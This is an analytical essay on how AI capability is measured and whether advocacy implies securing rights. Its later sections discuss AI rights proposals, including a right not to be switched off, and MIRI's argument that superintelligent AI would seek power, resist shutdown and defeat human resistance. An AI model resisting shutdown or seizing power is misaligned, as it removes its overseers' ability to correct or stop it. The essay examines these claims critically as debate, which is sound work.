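Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted intelligence measure, which *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines as any sum of an agent's performances with weights of zero or more. The following example shows how the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The scores are percentages, and the weights are listed in the order contracts, bugs, clocks.

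| | Translating contracts | Finding bugs | Reading clocks | Average with weights 40/40/20 | Average with weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 72 | 46 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 66 |

A software company would probably choose A, and a company that inspects dials and gauges would choose B. Neither would be wrong about what the systems can do.

Equal weights produce a tie here at 63.3, but that result depends on how finely someone has divided the tasks. If finding bugs in two programming languages counts as two tasks, with the same scores on each, the equal-weight averages become 67.5 for A and 62.5 for B. Splitting the clocks into wall clocks and wristwatches instead gives 52.5 for A and 65 for B.

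Some rankings hold whatever the weights. For example, a third system with scores of 95, 85 and 75 would beat both A and B. "More capable" is then a safe description if everyone agrees on the list of tasks. If the list includes every computable environment, Leike and Hutter's construction shows that no system beats another across the whole list.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Suppose both systems now reach 90% at reading clocks, A after 50,000 practice examples and B after 50. They have the same skill, but many people would call B more intelligent. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew or had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill is only the output of this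 process, and a developer who can supply unlimited priors or experience can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises.

Under the resource definition, A and B are both sufficiently capable of reading clocks once they have enough data, even though A needed a thousand times as much. Chollet's account focuses on this difference. Skill is what matters to someone who wants a clock read today, but someone who doesn't yet know what tasks will come up next year has reason to care about how efficiently a system learns.

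Efficiency is still relative to particular tasks, which Chollet makes explicit in his definition with the words "over a scope of tasks". His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. B may learn clocks quickly and contracts slowly, so combining its efficiencies into one measure requires weighting the tasks, just as combining its skills does.

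### Time horizons

Researchers who want a single number choose a finite set of tasks and a way to combine the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, combines results according to how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR timed human experts on a collection of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

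The curve is logistic, so the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

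The choice of 50% or 80% can therefore reverse a ranking too. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A second model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of about 11 minutes. The second model is better for someone who can easily check the work and try again, while the first is better for many people who can't.

In 2025, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

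METR has described other limits of its time horizons. In a January note, METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for the newest models. It saw little sense in caring whether one model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models succeeded at more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

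The most important limit is the range of tasks. The original tasks all involved software or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating computers through their screens. Horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon for software would then have a horizon of one to three minutes for visual computer use. METR estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A time horizon is therefore a general measure within a family of tasks, and METR says that it does not apply to every family.

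### From one number to a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted so that the gap between them predicts the model's score. This allows comparisons between models that have not taken all the same tests. But two models with the same index have the same predicted score on every benchmark, even if their strengths differ.

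In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) describe each model's capabilities with eight numbers. They compare their approach to the high jump. If we know an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height, but if we only know that she cleared the bar on 85% of her attempts, we also need to know how high it was each time.

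The researchers collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each question demanded of 18 mental capabilities, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one capability often demanded others too. A statistical model then estimated a system's eight capability levels from the questions it got right and wrong. As in Epoch's index, success depends on the gap between capability and demand, but here each question has up to eight gaps, and the least favorable one has the most effect.

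Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, and all six had similar strengths and weaknesses. On a logarithmic scale, they averaged 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts), 4.02 for language, 1.99 for planning and simulating actions, and 0.29 for object permanence, which involves keeping track of things that are out of sight. Some of this pattern could come from the ratings, since the researchers don't assume that a demand of 4 is equally hard for every capability.

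The researchers also checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose true capability levels they knew. When the statistical model had a separate constant for each system, the estimated shapes of the profiles had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, but the estimated overall levels had a correlation of only 0.12. This was because raising all of a system's capabilities and lowering its constant by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so nobody could tell from one system's answers alone whether the system was strong or the questions were easy. With one constant for all the systems, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. The method can therefore measure overall level, but only by comparison with other systems.

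The researchers also asked 410 employees in six kinds of jobs which of 18 work activities mattered most to them, and had them divide 100 points among the five capabilities that each chosen activity most needed. The researchers used these points to calculate a weighted average of each system's capabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, followed by Gemini 3 Flash, and the ranking changed very little across activities. The main exceptions were social activities, such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to third. When the researchers varied how far a strength could make up for a weakness, Gemini 3.1 Pro still led in 17 activities.

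This supports the view that one scale can be good enough, because 18 sets of weights produced nearly the same ranking of the systems. But the test was mild, because employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities in almost every activity, so the weights differed far less than in the example of the contracts and clocks. The systems were also all language models, and most of the questions were text. Employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required, so a system could rank first for an activity and still be unable to do it.

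### Can one scale rank every system?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale from less to more intelligent. To build such a scale, someone would have to sort all possible goals and environments into types, weight the types and combine the scores. They argue that if one way of doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another way that is about as plausible will always give a very different result.

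Using human abilities as the standard would not solve this. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find easy. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, and conclude that a system can have it despite making a bizarre mistake, and can score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities.

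Scott Alexander's blog essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends talking about intelligence as a single thing by comparing it to strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. We use one word for these abilities because they usually go together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

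With a correlation of 0.72, a person's score on one test is a useful but imperfect guide to their score on the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two tests rank two randomly chosen people in the same order about 76% of the time and in opposite orders the other 24%. Most of the disagreements will be over close cases, like Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexander accepts that even humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The remaining question is largely how strong the correlations are, which is an empirical matter and depends on which systems and tasks one compares. Alexander argues that they should be strong among language models because bigger networks with better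 designs and more training data tend to improve at many tasks together. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-2 at both parts of the SAT.

That reason is weaker for systems with different designs or different training. A person's high score on a reasoning test is some evidence that they can find the kitchen and make coffee. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a correlation found in one species need not hold outside it, and METR's coffee result suggests that this one does not hold for language models. A single scale is therefore reasonable for comparing successive language models on tasks done in text, but much less reasonable for comparing a language model with a person or a driverless car. Even when the scale works, a high overall level only makes success at a particular task more probable, so anyone who needs to know whether a system can do that task still has to test the system on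 it.

### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop generality as a goal. They argue that humans only seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks outside their range. Finite resources also favour specialists, since the more tasks a system has to cover, the less energy it can spend on each. No-free-lunch theorems also rule out a single best method for all tasks. They would therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist.

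They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but object to calling such a system general and to using humans as the benchmark.

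Goldfeder and colleagues also answer an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who hold that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because Hassabis and Musk make an unlimited claim, in the sense of the first section, while the reply concerns systems with limited resources.

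Learning speed is useful to measure, and it fits the earlier suggestion of stating how many further examples a system may have. A system is adaptable if it becomes capable of many different tasks after only a few examples of each. But speed alone can mislead, because a model may learn a new card game quickly only because it has already seen a thousand similar ones. Unlike Chollet's definition, the proposed measure as stated does not correct for such experience.

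The proposal also needs a list of tasks. It counts only tasks outside the human range that have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined precisely, though others have suggested economic value or the agreement of society. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but it matters for any ranking. If one system learns contract law in a day and clock reading in a month, and another does the reverse, which one is more adaptable depends on how much each task counts.

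## Advocacy and securing rights at scale

soycarts considered two tasks for Jane Goodall, advocating for chimpanzees' rights and securing those rights "at scale and in perpetuity". Goodall could advocate without anyone else's agreement, just as a system can learn contract law or learn to read clocks. To secure the rights, she would need lawmakers, judges and the people who keep chimpanzees to do most of the work. soycarts thought that Goodall fell short because she lacked flexibility, compute or data, but part of what she lacked may have been other people's cooperation rather than a resource of her own.

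### What each task requires

Suppose Goodall speaks to a parliamentary committee about a bill to ban keeping chimpanzees in cages. A panel of experienced campaigners reads the transcript before the committee votes. The panel can check whether her facts were right, whether she chose the arguments most likely to persuade this committee, whether she answered the main objections and whether a non-specialist could follow her. There is no agreed scale for grading speeches, but the panel can still set a pass mark. If she meets it, she has advocated well, even if the committee rejects the bill.

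Securing a right depends on other people. Lawmakers or judges have to grant it, officials have to recognise that it covers the holder, and somebody has to enforce it. Each step can happen without the next. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes American animal cruelty laws as a patchwork that police and prosecutors enforce unevenly, partly because they may lack the time or political will. In 2018 the Animal Legal Defense Fund tried to sue a neglectful owner on behalf of a horse named Justice, whose injuries needed lifelong care. Oregon's Supreme Court had already accepted that an animal can be the victim of a cruelty offence, but the group still had to establish that such a victim could recover damages.

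The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld showed in 1913 that the word "right" covers several legal relations. Each pairs a position that one party holds with a position that another party holds:

| The chimpanzee has | Somebody else has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | Its owner must not cage it |
| A privilege | No claim | Nobody can object in court if it climbs the trees in its reserve |
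| A power | A liability | Its guardian can start a case, and the owner then has to answer |
| An immunity | A disability | Parliament cannot remove its protection by an ordinary vote |

Campaigners for chimpanzees mostly want them to have claims. On Hohfeld's analysis, a chimpanzee's claim against its owner is the same relation as the owner's duty to the chimpanzee, described from the other side. The claim therefore consists in what other people must do, so even a complete description of Goodall would not include it.

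Securing rights at scale can mean securing them for more holders, in more jurisdictions or for longer. A petition for habeas corpus, a legal procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment, covers only one individual's confinement, so winning one elephant's release would not free every captive elephant. A law binds only the people in its own jurisdiction. A right lasts only as long as lawmakers choose not to repeal it, unless its holders also have an immunity against repeal.

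### Treating and healing

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction behind these two tasks in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Task verbs such as "treat", "run" and "look for" describe an activity. Achievement verbs such as "heal", "win" and "find" also imply that something beyond the activity is true. A doctor heals a patient only if the patient gets well, and a runner wins only if the others finish later. Two doctors may do the same things and only one of them heal her patient, because healing is not an extra activity that follows the treatment.

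"Advocate" is a task verb, and "secure" is an achievement verb. Adding correctly is also an achievement, since the answer has to be right, but once someone has set the sum, success depends only on the system's own output. Goodall's speech is not enough to secure rights, because other people also have to act, and they can refuse. "Persuade" lies in between, since it requires a listener to change her mind but does not require a parliament to act.

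Aristotle had made a similar point in the *Rhetoric*. He defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in each case, and wrote that its function is to find them, not to persuade. He compared it to medicine, where a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. A speaker who finds every good argument and loses may therefore be as skilled as one who wins. A doctor whose curable patients keep dying is probably a bad doctor, so results are still evidence of skill, but only where a cure or a persuasive argument was available.

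### What a coalition can bring about

Logicians who study games have defined this difference precisely. Each player has a set of strategies, each of which is a full plan for what to do in every situation the player might face. A coalition is any group of one or more players.

**A coalition C can bring about an outcome φ if and only if C has a joint strategy that leads to φ whatever strategies the other players choose.**

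In symbols, the condition is ∃s_C ∀s_others: φ. The existential quantifier comes first because C must have one plan that works against every possible response. In Marc Pauly's coalition logic, from around 2002, the condition is written [C]φ.

Only a coalition that includes enough lawmakers can enact a law. In a five-seat assembly that passes laws by majority, Goodall, who has no seat, can make her case on her own once the assembly has given her the floor. Her speech cannot guarantee a vote, because every member can vote no whatever anybody says. Any three members can enact the bill, but if only two join Goodall, the other three could vote it down.

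This standard is too strict for most ordinary uses of "can". Every customer could refuse to buy, so it implies that no car dealer can sell a car. A weaker standard drops "whatever the others choose" and requires only that the advocate have a strategy that leads to φ with probability at least p, given how the lawmakers respond to arguments. Their responses become part of the circumstances of the task, and anyone who claims that the advocate can bring about φ has to describe them.

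### Ten assemblies

Suppose an advocate wins each member of the five-seat assembly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. She needs at least three votes, so her chance of carrying the assembly is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose that securing the right at scale means carrying ten such assemblies.

| Chance of winning each member | One assembly | All ten assemblies |
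|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% |

At a skill level of 0.7, the advocate wins more than eight of the ten assemblies on average but usually loses at least one. At 0.9, she usually wins them all. Greater skill therefore matters more for the large task than for the small one. This supports soycarts's idea that more of the same resources could take an advocate from succeeding at the small task to succeeding at the large one.

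Defending the law over time is harder for the better advocate. Suppose each assembly votes on repeal every five years, and she, or a successor as good as she is, defends the law each time with the same chance of success. Over a century there are 210 votes, including the first ones, and the chance of winning them all is about 16%. If the risk at each vote never falls, the chance of never losing shrinks towards zero unless she is certain to win. A right has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk falls quickly enough that the sum of all future risks is finite. An immunity helps because it makes repeal votes rarer or repeal harder to pass.

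The 17% figure also depends on the assemblies deciding independently. If nine always copied the first, the weaker advocate would carry all ten 84% of the time. Real parliaments are probably somewhere in between, since one country's law can encourage or alarm its neighbours.

Other people can also limit what an advocate's skill achieves. If two of the five members will never agree, the advocate has to win all of the other three, which happens 34% of the time if the chance of winning each one is 0.7, and 73% if it is 0.9. If a president can veto the bill and no argument would persuade her to sign it, the chance of success is zero even for an advocate who always wins every member.

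### How much more persuasive can an advocate be?

The best recent evidence on persuasive skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading language models with several groups of people. Its four experiments included 6,923 listeners and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points.

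| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for cash prizes. Many of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

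The researchers closed the gap by making the AI write less and reply more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The models' parameters and training data stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the rate of output, which takes inference compute. The resource definition therefore captures something that matters for persuading one willing listener by text.

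The findings also show that someone can persuade well without advocating well. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A panel that graded the transcripts for accuracy might fail a persuader who won over more listeners than a rival who passed.

Among listeners who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. If five initially hostile assembly members responded like these listeners, the AI would win the assembly's vote about 46% of the time and the best human group about 22%. The AI's chance of winning the vote in all ten assemblies would be about one in 2,200. Real legislators have parties, voters and voting records to consider, so even these figures may be too high.

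A fourth experiment measured donations as well as opinions. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.9-point figure is more relevant to a right that has to survive the next election. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had not preregistered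 this follow-up, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### The elephants in Colorado

Judges who change their minds about an animal still need a legal rule that lets them act on their new view. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has sought a court that would apply habeas corpus to animals since 2013, when it filed an unsuccessful first petition for two captive chimpanzees. It later brought all the arguments and expert witnesses it had gathered to the case of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. Happy had passed the mirror test by touching a mark on her forehead that she could see only in her reflection. New York's highest court ruled against her in 2022, five to two.

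The group then petitioned on behalf of five elderly African elephants in a Colorado Springs zoo. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against the group 6–0. The court held that habeas corpus was not available to such animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be".

That wording matters for the resource definition because, under the court's rule, no amount of the evidence the group had spent years collecting about elephants' minds could have won the case. The group could have won only by persuading the justices to adopt a different rule, which perhaps a superhuman lawyer could have done. But if the only sign that the group lacked flexibility, compute or data is that it lost, then explaining the loss by that lack is circular, as it was with the mathematician who fails to conserve the environment.

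Some courts elsewhere have been more receptive. Reason reports that in 2020 the Islamabad High Court, ruling on a mistreated elephant, recognised a right of animals to live in conditions that meet their needs, and that in 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that the constitution's rights of nature cover animals. But Colombia's Constitutional Court refused habeas corpus to a bear named Chucho in 2020. The cases differ in their laws, facts and lawyers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the choice of court matters. Still, they make it hard to attribute the losses in New York and Colorado to poor advocacy alone. A better argument might have won the two additional votes needed to change the result in New York, but in Colorado the group won no votes.

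### Could AI systems win rights for themselves?

In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that language models differ fundamentally from animals such as elephants because they can plead for themselves rather than rely on humans to do it. He expects AI systems to be able to negotiate, trade, plan ahead and navigate the legal system. In his view, this will make them more like adult humans than animals, so they will benefit more from the freedom to own property and make contracts than from laws that only protect them from harm. He finds it plausible that the most powerful systems will eventually be able to look after their own interests without human help, but he still wants people to grant rights early, because systems that had to struggle for recognition might turn to violence.

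A critic replied in the comments that slaveholders in North America could talk to the people they enslaved and could have made agreements with them. Newborn babies can't talk or make agreements, and adults protect them anyway. So the ability to speak for oneself is neither enough to secure rights nor necessary for having them. The critic thinks people exploit others mainly because they benefit from it and have the power to do it.

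But Barnett relied on more than language. In the comment that the critic was answering, he compared relations between humans and AIs to those between stronger and weaker human groups, and argued that institutions and incentives usually decide whether the stronger group cooperates or oppresses. On this account, language matters because it makes trade and agreements possible. This view is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend mainly on what the stronger group stands to gain, which an eloquent speaker may not be able to change. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett also writes that giving legal rights to AIs that show signs of misaligned goals would probably be very unpopular, at least at first.

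In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue from incentives alone that AI systems about as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies already can. They model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as two players who can attack or leave each other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

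They argue that a right not to be switched off would not reliably solve this on its own, because it takes value from humans and gives it to AIs, and the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it later. In Hohfeld's terms, the AIs would have a claim but no immunity. Contracts create new value for both sides, so each has its own reason to keep the system going. In the model, each exchange earns each player 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than it could have gained by attacking.

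The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would in general only mean that more exchanges are needed, but if the players are impatient enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each player values the next exchange at a fraction δ of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, players who discount the future by more than about 20% a year would do better by attacking. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that the result depends on patience as well as the number of exchanges. It also depends on humans continuing to have something worth trading, as the article acknowledges.

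Even if the model is right, humans in it grant AI systems rights because they expect to gain, not because the systems argue for them. Salib and Goldstein insist that legislators would have to change the law, a slow process, because individual judges are unlikely to ignore written law even if they think AI rights make sense. They take no firm position on whether AIs should also have political rights such as voting. Without such rights, future governments could tax AIs so heavily that owning property would mean little to them. But foreign companies and non-citizens usually keep secure contract and property rights without full political rights.

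### From advocacy to rights, premise by premise

The inference from "capable of advocacy" to "capable of securing rights at scale" needs at least six premises:

1. The system can advocate well.
2. Good advocacy persuades the people who hear it.
3. Those people include enough of the lawmakers or judges who decide the matter.
4. Lawmakers and judges who agree with the case act on it.
5. People then obey the law, or officials make them.
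6. All this happens in every relevant jurisdiction, and it lasts.

Current language models plausibly satisfy the first premise in text, at least when somebody checks their facts. The second premise is true only on average, since just over half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the proposal afterwards. These conversations were also about ordinary policies. Listeners might trust an AI less when it argues for its own rights, because it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

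The experiments provide no evidence for the third premise, because the researchers recruited and paid their listeners. An advocate has to get busy people to listen when they may not want to. The fourth premise is doubtful for judges, for the reason Salib and Goldstein give. The donations show that it is less doubtful for small personal decisions, but a politician voting on a controversial bill risks more than a few pence. The uneven enforcement of cruelty laws counts against the fifth premise, and the fading effects and the arithmetic of ten assemblies count against the sixth.

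The inference also has a logical fault, because being able to do something implies being able to bring about its consequences only when they are sure to follow. Goodall can give a speech that may lead to a law, but this does not make her able to pass one. If each of the last five premises held with probability 0.9, given the ones before it, the chance that a good speech led to lasting rights everywhere would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

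Suppose two copies of the same system, with the same parameters, training data and compute, argue before the same assembly, one for a bill and the other against it. Both can advocate well. But if having enough resources were sufficient for securing an outcome, each would also secure the outcome it argued for, which is impossible. The logic of coalitions likewise implies that a coalition and its opponents can never both be able to bring about opposite outcomes. For a contested outcome, the resource definition therefore has to include the opponents and their resources in the task.

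### What more resources could supply

An advocate who falls short may lack standing (the legal capacity to bring a case), access to the people who decide, time, or their cooperation. More flexibility, compute and data would help with some of this:

| Missing condition | What more resources could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Find a friendlier jurisdiction or a human willing to sue | Oblige a court to accept the system as a party |
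| Access | Hold many conversations at once | Oblige officials to take part |
| Time | Prepare faster and campaign for longer | Bring forward elections or speed up appeals |
| Others' choices | Find better arguments and better offers | Move someone whom no argument or offer would move |

Compute would make the biggest difference to access. At 14 minutes per conversation and eight hours a day, one person would need about 80 years to talk to a million people. A system that held 1,000 conversations at once, day and night, would need less than ten days. This is the best support for soycarts's claim that Goodall was short of compute, since no human advocate can speak to people individually on that scale. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks and other controls can stop an AI from reaching its intended audience, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside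 a paid survey.

More data would help an advocate find the right court, the undecided legislators and the arguments that matter to them. More flexibility would allow a system to represent more complicated strategies, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the Nonhuman Rights Project lacked this. A highly capable system might also offer lawmakers something they want, such as a new medicine, and so win votes that no argument would. But a court or legislature has to confer standing. In the Colorado case, as Reason describes it, the court closed habeas corpus to nonhuman entities however sophisticated they are, so an articulate AI would seem to have no more access to it than an elephant.

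So only some versions of the task have a frontier of sufficient resources. If every member is open to persuasion and the right has to last 20 years, a better advocate may be enough. If someone with a veto will never agree, no combination of flexibility, compute and data makes an advocate sufficiently capable by persuasion, just as no combination makes a system able to predict a fair coin toss.

### Is the outcome a capability at all?

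One could argue that securing rights is never a capability of the advocate. Suppose the president who would never sign the bill loses an election to someone who signs whatever the assembly passes. The advocate's chance of success rises from zero to 84%, although nothing about her has changed. She does not seem to have become more capable. It seems more accurate to say that the assembly and the president can enact the law, and that she can ask them to. On this view, soycarts compared something Goodall could do with something that only other people could do.

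The reply is that every capability depends on circumstances. A chess champion's ability to win depends on the opponent, but we still consider winning at chess an ability. People who hire salespeople, doctors and lobbyists pay for results, and would learn too little from a panel that graded only technique. Other people's responses can also be regular enough to measure. In the persuasion experiments, the AI had an advantage over the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, which suggests that its ability to persuade listeners of that kind is stable.

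The reply works for outcomes that people can test repeatedly. "Carries assemblies of this kind 84% of the time" describes a general ability, even though it mentions the assemblies, so the president's defeat changes the advocate's opportunity without changing that ability. But securing chimpanzees' rights everywhere and forever is a single event that nobody can repeat, and opponents would adapt to the campaign, perhaps with equally good advocates of their own. Estimating how much the advocate changes the probability of such an event is more informative.

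If hearing her raises each member's probability of voting for the bill from 0.3 to 0.7, the assembly's chance of passing it rises from 16% to 84%. If each member would have voted for it with probability 0.7 anyway, the chance is still 84%, but her speech made no difference.

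## "Sufficiently capable" as a premise in arguments about AI risk

Goodall's skill at advocacy did not make her able to secure rights, although the two tasks seem close. People arguing about AI risk often make a larger jump, inferring from a system's overall capability that it will seek power or resist shutdown.

### The claim in logical form

Let c(S) be a system's level on some scale of capability, and let P be a property such as resisting shutdown. The usual claim is:

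**There is a level k such that every system S with c(S) ≥ k has P.**

In symbols, the claim is ∃k ∀S (c(S) ≥ k → P(S)). The level k has to be a point on a scale. Otherwise, "sufficiently capable" can mean only "capable enough for P to hold", and the claim becomes circular. It would then be true whatever P was.

The choice of scale can decide whether the claim is true. In the earlier example of contracts, bugs and clocks, system A averaged 72 and system B averaged 62 with one set of weights. With another set, A averaged 46 and B averaged 66. Suppose k is 65 and only A resists shutdown. With the first weights, only A scores above 65, so the claim holds for these two systems. With the second, only B scores above 65, and the claim is false because B doesn't resist shutdown.

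Even on an agreed scale, the claim is hard to refute unless somebody specifies k, the capability level at which it starts to apply. A docile system at level 80 shows only that k is above 80. If nobody ever builds a system at level k, the claim is true but implies no danger. An argument for risk therefore also needs the premise that developers will reach k.

The other gap is that c measures what a system can do, while P is usually something it tends to do. Reversing the sign of a chess program's score made it play to lose without weakening its search. A risk argument has to include a reason why greater ability would lead to a particular tendency.

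### One argument, step by step

MIRI's *The Problem* is a detailed argument of this kind. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that wants a worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, so ASI will probably follow soon after human-level AI.
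2. ASI will be able to complete complex tasks over long periods, which requires persistent pursuit of goals.
3. Current training methods cannot reliably give ASI the goals its developers want.
4. Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so ASI will seek them and treat human interference as an obstacle.
5. ASI will be able to defeat human resistance.

The conclusion is that ASI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They expect that safer ASI designs exist in principle.

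Defining ASI as better than humans at everything avoids the problem of weights, because a system that wins at every task wins on any weighting. But no existing system is like that, so the evidence has to come from systems that are good at particular tasks. The argument moves from one task to another in at least four places:

| Evidence | Conclusion | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs soon passed the best humans at Go | AI will soon pass them at science and everything else | AI can learn the other skills about as readily as Go |
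| A system completes long tasks | It will persist when people try to stop it | Its persistence extends to obstacles of that kind |
| ASI thinks far faster than people | It develops technology far faster | Thinking, more than experiments or materials, limits progress |
| Chess programs beat every human | ASI would win a conflict with humanity | Nothing people could do would stop it |

MIRI recounts that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days, without studying any human games. But a Go program can play itself millions of times and determine the winner from the rules, while drug trials and peace negotiations give slower and less certain feedback. MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so today's uneven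 models don't contradict its argument. MIRI still needs a reason to think that the remaining gaps will all close.

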